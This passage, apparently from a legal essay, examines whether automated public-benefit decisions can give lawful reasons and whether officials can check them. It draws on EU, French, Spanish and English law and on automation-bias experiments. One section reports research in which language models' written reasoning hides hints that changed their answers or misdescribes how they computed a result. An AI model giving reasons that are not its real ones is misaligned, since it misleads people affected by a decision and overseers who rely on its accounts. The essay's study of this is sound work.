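Whether software can meet the duty to give reasons depends partly on what "explanation" means, because people use the word for three different things.

### Publishing, explaining and justifying

An authority publishes how its system works when it releases, for example, the source code or a description of the rules. It explains a decision when it tells the tenant what led the system to refuse her application, for instance that the tax register reported an income of €2,060. It justifies the decision when it shows that the law, applied to the true facts, requires or permits a refusal.

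An authority can do any of these without the others. If the city published all its code, the tenant still wouldn't know which income figure the program had used. If the city told her truthfully that the system had refused her because of her postcode, it would have explained the decision without justifying it. And a good lawyer could write a sound justification for a refusal caused by a software fault.

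Publishing information does little good if nobody can use it. In *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems*, Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga (2025) use an older distinction between nominal transparency, where information is merely available, and effective transparency, where people can understand it and act on it. They think most work on explaining AI has similar faults: lay people can't follow it, it covers only the model's inner workings, and it gives them no way to change anything.

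The legal duty to give reasons at least addresses the last fault, since one of its main purposes is to let people challenge a decision in court. For the same reason, the duty is mostly about justifying the decision. A court examines whether the facts and the law support the refusal, and an explanation of how the system works helps only so far as it bears on that.

### Two refusals

The city's income check can produce a good statement of reasons automatically. Its letter could cite the rule that household income must not exceed €2,000, give the recorded income of €2,060 with the name of the register and the date, and state that the tenant therefore fails the condition. She can check every part of this. The letter should also state whether anyone has considered the hardship clause.

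The letter reliably gives the real reason only if the program produces it from the same rule that it applied. In many offices a separate template supplies the wording, so a programmer can change the rule and forget to update the template, and the tenant then receives a reason that is clear but false.

The hardship predictor, which was trained on ten years of officials' rulings, is harder to explain. Suppose it makes a very large number of calculations on a tenant's file and returns a score of 0.41, and the city refuses everyone below 0.5. The city can print the data, the score and the threshold. But it has no rule to print that connects the data to the score, because no line of the program states when care costs amount to undue hardship. So the city cannot explain in its letter why a refusal would not be an undue hardship for the tenant, which is what she most needs to know.

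### What the technical means can prove

Any later check of a decision depends on traceability, which requires logs and version records. For the income check, the log might show that on 3 March version 14 of the program received an income figure of €2,060 from the tax register and applied the limit then in force. If the figure in the register is corrected in May, the city can tell that the error was in the data rather than the program, and it can find everyone else whose data came from the same faulty batch.

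For a learned system, the city must also keep the trained model. For a language model, it needs the exact instructions, the settings and any documents the model looked up. Keeping all this can be difficult if the city rents the model from a company that replaces it every few months. Even the same model may answer the same question differently on two runs. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and their users must generally keep the logs for at least six months, but many court cases last longer than that. Even a perfect log can only prove what the system did, not that the outcome was right, and for a neural network it contains no reasons that a person could read.

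Some learned models are simple enough for people to read. The city could train a scorecard that gives three points for care costs above 15% of income, two for rent arrears and one for a child under six, and grants the allowance at five points. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use models like this for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. A tenant with four points can see exactly why she was refused, and the explanation must be accurate because the points determine the result. To justify the refusal, the city still has to say why the law should give care costs three points rather than four. A scorecard also can't take account of a doctor's letter, and the city fetters its discretion if it lets the points settle every case.

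Another method is to tell the tenant what would have changed the result, such as "with monthly care costs of €450 instead of €380, you would have received the allowance". Computer scientists call this a counterfactual explanation. The city can prove it by running the same file again with only that figure changed, and the method works on any system, however opaque. But many such statements can be true of the same refusal. The tenant might also have received the allowance with one more child or a different postcode, and the city chooses which of these to mention, so she may not learn that her postcode affected the result.

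Feature scores are meant to divide the result among all the inputs. A program analyses the model after the fact and calculates, for instance, that income lowered the tenant's score by 0.20 and care costs raised it by 0.12. These figures describe a departure from an average applicant, and the analyst chooses which average to use. They can also mislead. In 2020, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race on real cases but not on the artificial test cases that two popular scoring methods, LIME and SHAP, rely on. The methods then attributed the decisions to harmless features. Feature scores can help an engineer detect that a model relies heavily on postcodes, but they are weak evidence for a court, and a score of −0.20 for income is not a reason under a hardship clause.

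### Whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones

Unlike these methods, a language model can write a paragraph that looks like an official's reasons. For the tenant, it might write that her care costs are substantial but temporary, that she has savings of €3,000, and that a refusal would therefore not cause undue hardship. This is a justification in the legal sense, and a court can check it against the file, but the model may have refused for some other reason.

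*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) tested whether a model's written reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a clue to the answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured option A. When the clue changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39% of the time. In the other cases, the models generally gave other reasons for their answers.

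In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, examined how a model added 36 and 59. One set of its internal components estimated the approximate sum while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got the answer, the model described carrying the one, as children learn at school. It had apparently learned this explanation from texts written by people, although it did the addition differently.

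Arcuschin and colleagues found smaller problems when they used more natural questions (*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, 2025). They asked models whether X was bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y was bigger than X, then counted how often a model systematically gave contradictory answers and argued plausibly for both. The rate was 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind add that a model's written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it.

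These models are well over a year old, and none of the tests used administrative files, so the percentages are little evidence of how a current model would handle a hardship application. The hint experiments are still worrying for the city, because a file contains many potential hints, such as an earlier refusal, a foreign name or an official's irritated note. Any of these could sway the result without appearing in the reasons. The contradiction test is more encouraging, though a model can give consistent explanations and still omit what influenced its decision.

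### The French rules

French law links an authority's power to automate decisions to its ability to explain them. In 2018, parliament allowed authorities to take individual decisions by algorithm alone. A group of senators objected that authorities would be giving up their power to assess individual situations, and that with self-learning algorithms they would not know which rules they had applied.

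The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law. The Conseil, which reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, reasoned that the law only let an authority apply rules and criteria that it had defined in advance. It then set out three conditions for relying on an algorithm alone:

- The decision must state that it rests on an algorithm, and the authority must disclose the algorithm's main features on request.
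- The person must be able to appeal within the administration, which may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone. A court can review the decision too, and can demand the algorithm's characteristics.
- The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnic origin.

Under the first condition, the authority may not base a decision on the algorithm alone if it cannot disclose how the algorithm works without harming an interest that the administrative code protects, such as public security. This is unusual because secrecy normally limits what the citizen may learn, not what the authority may automate. The restriction gives the authority a good reason to choose a system whose workings it can disclose.

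The Conseil constitutionnel also required the authority to keep control of the algorithm and any changes to it, so that the authority can explain to the person affected, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how it applied the algorithm to them. The Conseil concluded that an algorithm able to revise its own rules cannot be the sole basis of a decision without the authority's control and validation.

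This does not ban all learned systems. The city could train its predictor once, test it and freeze it, so that it no longer revised anything. But freezing a model doesn't make it intelligible, and the authority would still have to explain in detail how the model treated this tenant. It is also doubtful whether millions of numerical weights count as criteria that the authority "defined in advance". The Conseil allowed automation because the authority would know the rules, so the stricter reading, that weights do not count, seems closer to its reasoning. The hardship application would probably fail in France anyway, because the receipts reveal a child's health.

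### What the person affected may learn

Article 15 of the GDPR gives a person the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this included a right to an explanation of the person's own case. The Court of Justice of the European Union settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025), ruling that it does.

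A mobile phone company refused a woman in Austria a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a bad risk. The agency told her little more than that it gave certain data about her equal weight, and the information it supplied even suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian court ordered the agency to tell her how it had assessed her, but it added nothing. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the order, thought the agency had done enough.

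The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result. The agency had to explain this briefly and intelligibly, however complex its system was. A formula or a detailed list of every step would not be enough, since she could not be expected to understand it. The judges suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell her how far different data about her would have changed the result, might be enough.

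The judgment concerned a company, but Article 15 applies equally to a public authority that uses a machine to decide. The tenant could therefore ask which of her data the hardship predictor had used and how they had led to the refusal. The word "actually" is probably the most important for language models. If the model refused her because of her postcode but cited her savings, the city would have given her an intelligible but false explanation.

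She would have trouble proving this. A court-appointed expert in the Austrian case wanted the agency to disclose the formula, the woman's value on each factor, and other people's scores over a year, so that the woman could check the explanation. The judges did not grant all of this. If the agency believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the woman may see. National law cannot impose a general ban on access to trade secrets, as Austria's had. Letting the authority or court decide is a reasonable compromise as long as it has someone who can understand the material.

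Article 86 of the AI Act also lets a person demand a clear account of an AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers most high-risk systems. It applies when an authority bases a decision on the system's output, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person believes that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be fully automated, so the tenant would have this right even if an official had signed the refusal after looking at the score. But it applies only where EU law does not already provide such a right, and it would not cover the simple income check. An authority might also satisfy the wording by explaining that the score was one of three factors, without explaining the score. The article may have little practical effect before the high-risk duties start in December 2027.

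### What the public may inspect

Spain's Supreme Court has ruled on whether outsiders may inspect the code of BOSCO, a program that decides for the state who qualifies for an electricity discount meant for poor and vulnerable households. The electricity company enters the applicant's data, and BOSCO checks them and returns a green or red flag, which the company must follow. BOSCO gives a reason for a red flag only when it could not complete the check. Otherwise, applicants have no way to find out the reason.

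Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, concluded that BOSCO was wrongly rejecting widows and requiring large families to give a form of consent that the rules did not mention. Civio asked for the source code. In 2019, Spain's transparency council granted it the technical specification and the test results but not the code, and two courts upheld that decision. According to Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, the litigation lasted six years.

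The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* of 11 September 2025 ordered the government to hand over the code. The government had objected mainly on copyright and security grounds. The judges accepted that the state owned the copyright, but thought this mattered less because the administration had created the program to carry out a public task and did not need to sell it. They suggested that conditions such as a ban on passing the code on could deal with most of the remaining risk.

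A government expert body had warned that revealing source code makes the security weaknesses of any application more serious. The judges answered that this argument applies to every program, so accepting it would mean that nobody could ever see any code. They added that outside scrutiny can also expose weaknesses early, and that Spain had published the code of its Covid contact-tracing app. They also reasoned that an attack on BOSCO could do only limited damage, since the government's own lawyers had described it as a merely auxiliary tool.

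The Tribunal Supremo's central argument was that Spanish law requires reasons for automated decisions too, and that BOSCO's reasoning lies in the parameters written into its code. A description of what the program was supposed to do was not enough, because Civio wanted to find out whether it actually did that. The court also gave weight to the lack of an independent authority checking such programs, and to the fact that an error in an automatic system is repeated across many decisions. It held that transparency "may require, on occasion" access to public code, but did not create a general right to all of it.

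This ruling is compatible with the EU judgment, which treated a formula as no explanation, because the two courts had different readers in mind. A person who has lost a benefit needs a short account of her own case, while a watchdog needs the program's exact instructions. The Tribunal Supremo also noted that the GDPR's right to an explanation is not the same as access to source code. An authority that provides only one of the two leaves one of these needs unmet. If BOSCO had printed "consent missing" next to the red flag, some families might have spotted the error years before any court saw the code.

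The reasoning also suits BOSCO because people wrote its rules, so Civio can compare a line of the code with a line of the decree. The hardship predictor's source code would mostly show how the city had trained it. Its behaviour would depend on the trained weights, which nobody can compare with a decree line by line. To check a learned system, a watchdog would need to run it on files the watchdog chose. A court that followed the purpose of the BOSCO judgment might grant that access, but the judgment did not have to consider it.

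### The human standard

Some lawyers think it is a mistake to demand access to a machine's inner workings. Olsen, Slosser and colleagues argue in *What's in the Box?* (2019) that administrative law already has a standard for explanations given by people, and that machines should meet the same standard and no higher one. They developed the proposal in a 2021 book chapter of the same title.

Olsen and colleagues give the example of a Danish parent who stays at home with a sick child and claims compensation for lost earnings. The law grants it if the illness is serious, chronic or long-term. If the municipality refuses, it has to name the provision and the illness and explain why the illness does not qualify, perhaps by referring to a list of diagnoses. It does not have to describe what went on in the caseworker's brain, or her education and life history. Olsen and colleagues conclude that the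 workings of an algorithm are just as irrelevant to the legal duty to explain. They support openness about algorithms for the sake of public trust, but they don't think it should be a condition for an authority to use them.

The standard for human officials is fairly demanding. According to *What's in the Box?*, Danish law requires reasons to be truthful, to cover the whole decision and to relate to the particular case. In European law more generally, an authority must explain a decision more thoroughly the more it interferes with someone's life and the more discretion the authority had. A three-line explanation could be enough for the tenant at the income limit, but the tenant who applied under the hardship clause would be entitled to a proper discussion of her care costs.

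To make sure machines meet the standard, the chapter proposes two arrangements. In one, the office randomly splits its cases in half. An algorithm drafts the decisions for one half, officials draft the rest, and a senior official finalises them all. The office then retrains the algorithm on the final decisions. Because officials still draft some decisions from scratch, the algorithm can pick up new developments, such as a newly recognised illness, instead of learning only from its own output.

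The other arrangement is an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to judge whether a machine can think by whether its written answers pass for a person's. An official and the algorithm each draft a decision in the same case. A senior official then chooses the more convincing draft, without knowing which is which, and finalises the decision from it. If the machine's reasons are regularly vague or miss the point, the senior official will choose the human's draft instead.

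This comparison would be a good way to find out whether a system writes acceptable reasons, and much better than asking the vendor. But it tests drafts that a person will finalise, so it only indirectly supports letting the system issue decisions that nobody reads. The city could at most keep running it on a sample of cases after automating the rest. The comparison is also expensive, since an official still has to draft every decision in it.

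A bigger problem is that the official chooses the more convincing draft. When the proposal appeared, software struggled to write a paragraph about a sick child that could pass for a person's, but language models now do this easily. Officials could choose a model's draft in nearly every comparison even if its reasons had nothing to do with the model's decision, so the comparisons would not test whether the draft meets Danish law's requirement that reasons be truthful.

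### Whether human reasons are any better

Defenders of the human standard can reply that officials, too, often find their reasons after they have decided. An official may dislike a tenant, decide to refuse her, and only then look for a paragraph of the law that supports the refusal. The official may not know she has done this. If courts accept her reasons without examining her mind, it seems unfair to reject a model's reasons because researchers have examined the model.

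This reply is convincing for a bound decision. If the tenant's income is above the limit, the refusal is correct however the official or the program reached it, and a judge can establish that from the file. It would be odd to annul a correct tax bill because the software reached it in an unusual way.

This argument is much less convincing for discretionary decisions, because their lawfulness depends on what the authority took into account. A refusal is unlawful if the official based it on the tenant's nationality, even if a fair official could have justified it on other grounds. Courts can infer the official's reasons from her emails, her answers to questions and her decisions in similar cases. Asking a model why it refused only produces another explanation, as doubtful as the one it already gave.

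Models are easier to test for discrimination than officials are. The city can give a model the same file a thousand times and change only the nationality, but an official can't forget a case and decide it afresh. If the rate of refusals rises when the nationality changes, the city has better evidence of discrimination than courts usually get about a person. The comparison with officials is therefore a good argument against demanding that every learned system be readable, but it does little to justify trusting a well-written letter, because an authority that can test whether the reasons are true has little excuse for not doing so.

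### What would settle the question for learned systems

The question is mostly settled for rule-based systems. They can give the reasons the law requires, and one that doesn't, such as BOSCO, is badly designed. For learned systems, the answer depends on evidence that an authority could collect before automating any decisions.

The city could take 500 closed hardship files and have the model decide each one and write its reasons. The city would then change the facts that the reasons rely on. If the model's stated reason for refusing was that the care costs were temporary, it should usually decide differently once the file describes them as permanent. The decision should stay the same when the city changes details that the reasons do not mention and that should not matter, such as the tenant's name, her postcode or the tone of an official's note. Officials could do the same exercise, with each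 version of a file going to a different official.

If the model's reasons predicted its decisions at least as well as the officials' reasons predicted theirs, it would be hard to argue that a machine cannot give reasons in the sense administrative law has always accepted. If the model's reasons did worse, the city should not let it write reasons for its own refusals, however well it did in a blind comparison. The city would have to repeat the test for every new version of the model, and the test would miss the effect of any irrelevant fact that nobody thought to change. A court would still have to decide whether reasons that pass the test satisfy the duty to give reasons, which judges developed with people in mind.

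An authority can avoid part of the problem by using a language model only to find facts and a rule-based program to make the decision. The model might find, for example, that the register counted one overtime payment twice, and cite the payslip that proves it. The program would then apply the income limit to the corrected figure and print the reasons. The tenant could check the finding against her own payslip, so it would not matter how the model noticed the error. This design suits bound decisions with messy facts. It does not work for the hardship clause, which the city cannot turn into fixed rules without fettering its discretion.

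## Whether an official can verify what the system produced

A refusal letter can give clear reasons and still be based on a wrong income figure. Most of the views depend on an official noticing the error, either before the letter goes out or after the tenant complains. Verification means checking an output against the facts, the law and the circumstances of the case, with the power to change the output. Researchers have tested how well people do this, first with risk scores and more recently with language models.

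### What a check consists of

To check a refused housing allowance properly, an official would have to:

1. Confirm the inputs, for example by comparing the income in the register with the tenant's payslips.
2. Confirm that the right version of the rules or the model ran.
3. Look for facts the system could not see, such as a doctor's letter or something the tenant said on the phone.
4. Reach her own view of the case.
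5. Compare her view with the output.
6. Confirm the output or override it, with reasons.

For the income check, this takes a few minutes, because the payslips show any overtime that the register counted twice.

The hardship predictor is much harder to check. The official can confirm what data went in and which version of the model ran, but she can't trace how it produced 0.41. She has to read the whole file and decide for herself whether a refusal would cause undue hardship, which is the work the predictor was supposed to save her. In general, a system whose answers must be checked saves time only if checking an answer is easier than working it out.

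An official also can't confirm inputs she never sees. Since April 2026, a language model has summarised the transcripts of British asylum interviews for the civil servants who decide the claims. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that the Home Office checked 203 summaries and 45 failed. It has not published the form it used to mark them, so outsiders can't tell how many of those failures could have changed a decision. Claimants can correct the record of their interview, but they never see the summary. An official can still catch a bad summary by going back to the transcript, but then the summary saves her little time. According to the Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the Open Rights Group, a British campaign organisation, wants the Home Office to suspend its AI asylum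 tools.

### What the official needs

The official needs legal power to change the result. Stevens & Bolton's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), a law firm's summary of the British regulator's draft guidance, lists real authority, an understanding of the basis for the output, and the ability to challenge or override it. An office can weaken this power without changing the law, for instance by requiring a supervisor's signature for every override.

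The official also needs information that the program did not have or did not use. If her screen shows only the register entry and the result, she can only repeat the program's comparison.

Officials also need time to check a system's output, and they may not correct it if disagreeing takes too much effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people did an annotation task with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A review by Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, concluded that people are especially likely to skip independent checks when they have a lot to attend to. If confirming a refusal takes one click and overriding it requires a form, the city is encouraging officials to confirm.

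Training has to cover the law as well as the software. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes work with the unemployment office in Colorado, whose labour and employment code runs to nearly 400,000 words. It also mentions an adjudicator in California who still called himself "the new guy" after 17 years.

Finally, the official must not suffer for disagreeing with the system. If she confirms a wrong refusal, she can put part of the blame on software that the whole office relies on, but if she overrides a correct one, she alone is to blame. She also needs to be able to leave a case open while she finds out more. Her superiors may have to encourage this, because *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people with access to AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice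 was wrong and they had an incentive to be accurate. One of the studies analysed 310 Americans who answered questions online and had no file to consult or anyone to phone. An official can usually look further into a case, so "I don't know yet" is often the right answer for her.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with human oversight. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to

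- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or not use the system at all
- stop the system

According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, the authority that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

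These articles cover the official's power and training, and a court could read "support" as including time. But neither expressly requires her to open the file, form her own view or look at every case. When the duties start to apply in December 2027, the city could argue that it complies if trained officials watch a dashboard and step in when something looks odd.

The Act comes closest to requiring a real check in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. However, the rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law. States are most likely to use such systems in those areas.

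Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the developer has to make overseers aware of it, while the authority controls many of its causes, such as workload and whether officials have to answer for their decisions. They fear that developers will only print a warning, and they argue that the law should require measures that reduce the bias. They also expect the bias to be hard to prove, because a single wrong confirmation does not show that an official was biased, and in many cases nobody knows what the unbiased decision would have been. A tenant who suspects that the official merely clicked "confirm" would therefore find it hard to win on this ground.

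### The duty of inquiry in English law

An older test in English law applies to the person who makes the decision. In *Secretary of State for Education and Science v Tameside* (1977), a newly elected council had decided to keep its grammar schools, which its predecessor had agreed to replace with comprehensives. The council had little time to select pupils, and teachers were threatening not to cooperate. The minister thought the council was being unreasonable and directed it to carry out the old scheme, but he lost in the House of Lords.

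Lord Diplock considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to get the information needed to answer it. That question was whether it was unreasonable for the council to go ahead, not just whether its selection procedure was satisfactory. The minister had not found out whether the council could make a reasonably satisfactory selection without the teachers' help.

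This test fits the hardship predictor well. An official who refuses the tenant because of a score of 0.41 may have answered the question of what her colleagues would have done instead of whether a refusal would cause undue hardship. If she has seen only the score, she may also lack the information to assess hardship.

Samiul Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that an authority's duty of inquiry should cover the system as well as the case. (Aziz Huq, who proposed the right to a well-calibrated machine decision, is a different author.) If AI materially influences a decision, the authority should make reasonable inquiries into whether the system is suitable and reliable, and inquire further the more it relies on it. The argument addresses a gap in British legislation, whose four safeguards for automated decisions do not apply once a human is meaningfully involved.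 The law firm Browne Jacobson similarly warns, in its article *AI in local decision making*, that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain the origin, relevance or quality of the key inputs.

The weakness of *Tameside* is that courts seldom find a breach. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), a dispute about the remains of Richard III, the court said that how far to inquire is mainly the authority's decision. Judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have been satisfied with the inquiries made. The Court of Appeal added in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider the discretion, the more important it is for the decision-maker to have the relevant information. This helps hardship applicants more than people refused by the income check. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case that suggests a stricter duty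 for some decisions to detain migrants.

Samiul Huq reports that the legal scholar Paul Craig doubts the usual standard is strict enough where AI contributes significantly to a decision. Huq thinks it is adequate, because when an authority relies heavily on a system, information about the system's reliability may become essential to a rational decision. Even so, the city could probably meet this part of the duty with one good validation study, without examining any tenant's file more closely.

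### When a check reduces errors

Suppose a system gets a share *e* of its cases wrong. Officials review every case, correct a share *d* of the errors, and wrongly change a share *f* of the correct outputs. The share of wrong decisions after the review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

The first term counts the errors that officials missed and the second counts the errors that they introduced.

If the city makes 100,000 decisions a year and the system gets 2% of them wrong, there are 2,000 errors. If officials review every decision and correct half of the errors, 1,000 remain. If they also wrongly change 1% of the 98,000 correct outputs, they add 980. The city would then have paid for 100,000 reviews and have 20 fewer errors, lowering the error rate from 2% to 1.98%.

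Review by officials reduces the number of errors only if *ed* is greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the system's error rate, *d* is the chance that an official corrects a wrong output, and *f* is the chance that an official spoils a correct one. Officials must therefore be more than 49 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a correct one if the error rate is 2%, and more than four times as likely if it is 20%.

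| System's error rate (*e*) | Errors corrected (*d*) | Correct outputs spoiled (*f*) | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50% | 1% | 1.98% |
| 2% | 50% | 0.1% | 1.10% |
| 2% | 80% | 3% | 3.34% |
| 20% | 50% | 1% | 10.8% |
| 20% | 20% | 5% | 20% |

In the third row, officials catch most of the errors and still make the overall result worse. This can happen because *d* and *f* tend to rise together. A suspicious official overrides more outputs, both wrong and correct, which is why Laux and Ruschemeier warn that measures against automation bias may lead to overcorrection. To improve the result, an official must be able to tell wrong outputs from correct ones.

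Whether an official can verify what the system produced depends partly on how well officials decide such cases without help. Magesh and colleagues cite a finding that 44% of denials under SNAP, the American food assistance programme, are incorrect. An office with that record is unlikely to be good at finding a machine's mistakes unless its reviewers get more time or better information than its staff had before.

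The formula also counts every error equally. If officials review only refusals, the errors they correct are wrongful refusals, and any they add are mistaken payments to households just above the limit. The city could reasonably accept one mistaken payment to avoid wrongly refusing one family, and then the review is worthwhile even if the total number of errors hardly changes.

### Experiments with risk scores and recommendations

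In 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in which 2,140 laypeople made simulated decisions about releasing defendants before trial or granting government loans. An algorithm's risk scores could improve their predictions, but seeing the scores also changed how they weighed risk against other aims. In the loan exercise, participants became more cautious and gave out 8.3% less aid. In the pretrial exercise, the shift increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%.

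A hardship score could likewise make officials better at predicting evictions and worse at applying the clause, which also covers other kinds of hardship. But the participants were members of the public, with no legal training and no superior or court to answer to, so the percentages are weak evidence about a real office.

In three experiments in the Netherlands, published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc found no automation bias, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a group stereotype, whether it came from an algorithm or an expert. This pattern, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, did not appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, which took place shortly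 after the childcare benefits scandal. They suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, the result may not last, and a survey exercise can't show how the same officials would behave when tired after a long day.

In another 2023 study, Selten and colleagues gave 124 Dutch police officers recommendations from a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. The officers trusted and followed advice that agreed with their professional intuition. Adding explanations made no difference to their trust. Relying on intuition would help officers correct the system's mistakes if their intuition was good, but would otherwise lead them to reject good advice. The experiment couldn't measure which happens more often on patrol, where officers learn from the results.

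The EU's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would stop a biased system. About 1,400 human resources and banking workers in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. Because they knew this kind of work, the result is harder to dismiss than results from laypeople. But the cases were artificial, and unlike public authorities, private recruiters and bankers do not owe applicants a hearing or written reasons.

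Both Dutch studies suggest that an official is least likely to catch an error she would have made herself. If the hardship predictor learned from ten years of rulings that were too harsh on foreign carers, the officials who made those rulings will probably find its refusals convincing.

### Experiments with language models

More recent trials have used language models and people who work with benefit claimants. For *LLMs in social services* (2026), Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles between May and July 2025. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about SNAP, based on errors that government offices commonly make. A control group of 31 had no help. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion next to each question, and the researchers set the share of correct suggestions at one of ten levels, from 53% to 100%.

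Caseworkers in the control group answered 49% of the questions correctly. Those whose chatbots were right at least 96% of the time scored 76%, but would have scored higher by accepting every suggestion. Those whose chatbots were right between 80% and 93% of the time scored only 73%.

For 35 questions, some caseworkers saw a wrong suggestion. Without help, caseworkers answered these questions correctly 38% of the time. Accuracy was about 18 percentage points lower with a wrong suggestion and rose to 73% with a correct one. On easy questions, which at least three quarters of the control group had answered correctly, a wrong suggestion cut accuracy by about two thirds.

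These figures give rough values for the formula. The caseworkers corrected about 19% of wrong suggestions (*d*) and gave a wrong answer despite a correct suggestion 27% of the time (*f*). If a chatbot is wrong 15% of the time, about the rate the researchers found for a real one built for this work, about 35% of the answers would be wrong after such a review, because the caseworkers would add far more errors than they removed. They still did much better with a good chatbot than on their own.

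The caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its true accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. They agreed with accurate and inaccurate chatbots about equally often, and some caseworkers tended to agree more than others.

Real officials would probably do better than this. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, and participants spent well under a minute on a typical question. Participants also help people apply for many different programmes and do not decide claims, so they know SNAP less well than the staff of a government office. The trial is therefore most informative about reviewers who have little time and cannot consult the rules, conditions that may also exist in a busy office.

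Magesh and colleagues worked with the officials who decide unemployment claims in Colorado. Their system suggested topics to follow up and drafted questions to claimants and employers, which the officials could edit. In a randomised trial on real past cases, the officials rated the system highly, and fact-finding with it was much better than in the office's historical record. But officials who worked without it did just as well and as quickly.

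If the researchers had compared the system only with the historical record, they would have credited it with an improvement it did not cause. The unaided officials may have taken more care because they knew someone was assessing their work. This would be a problem for any trial that measures how many errors officials catch, since they may catch fewer in their everyday work. The Colorado system helped with questions and did not propose decisions, so the trial does not measure how well officials would catch a wrong refusal.

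### Checks in working offices

The best evidence that officials can catch errors comes from Allegheny County, where child protection staff who answer calls about suspected neglect see a score for each family. De-Arteaga and colleagues found in 2020 that a technical fault had caused the system to show wrong scores for some calls. Staff were less likely to follow the score in these cases, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

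Unlike the participants in most of the experiments, the staff had information besides the score, including what the caller told them. The study covers only one county, and it shows that staff resisted wrong scores but doesn't show that they were right about each child.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that this might apply more widely. It counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks that matched their work. The studies that did find the bias among experts on realistic tasks had much weaker evidence of it than the others. Many of the rest used online workers, who have a reason to finish quickly and no stake in the answer. The Joint Research Centre's result shows that expertise does not always prevent the bias, but evidence from laypeople probably overstates the problem.

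Poland's job centres give less reason for confidence in officials' checks. From 2014, software sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could receive. Clerks could change the result but rarely did, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. This does not prove that they failed to check, since a very accurate system would also need few corrections. To find out, someone would have to reassess a sample of cases without knowing the software's answer. But the software used only a short set of questions, so it seems unlikely that it was right nearly every time.

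Frequent overrides don't prove that officials are checking a system's output carefully. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recounts a 2018 finding by Megan Stevenson that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back. The judges may have learned where the tool was wrong, or they may just have returned to their habits. Staff can also stop consulting a tool. The Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that use tended to decline during a 14-week pilot of a chatbot for caseworkers in Los Angeles.

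### Deciding before seeing the output

The city could hide the software's answer until the official has entered her own. Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs with 199 people in 2021. The designs reduced over-reliance more than adding explanations alone, but participants liked the most effective ones least. Together with the Colorado trial, this suggests that an authority should not choose its procedure by asking officials which one they prefer.

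The participants in that experiment did a task about food and had no backlog of cases. In an office, an official who decides first takes as long as one working without the software, so the city would lose most of the time it hoped to save. That loss of time is reasonable for hardship applications. For the income check, the city could have officials decide first on a random sample of cases.

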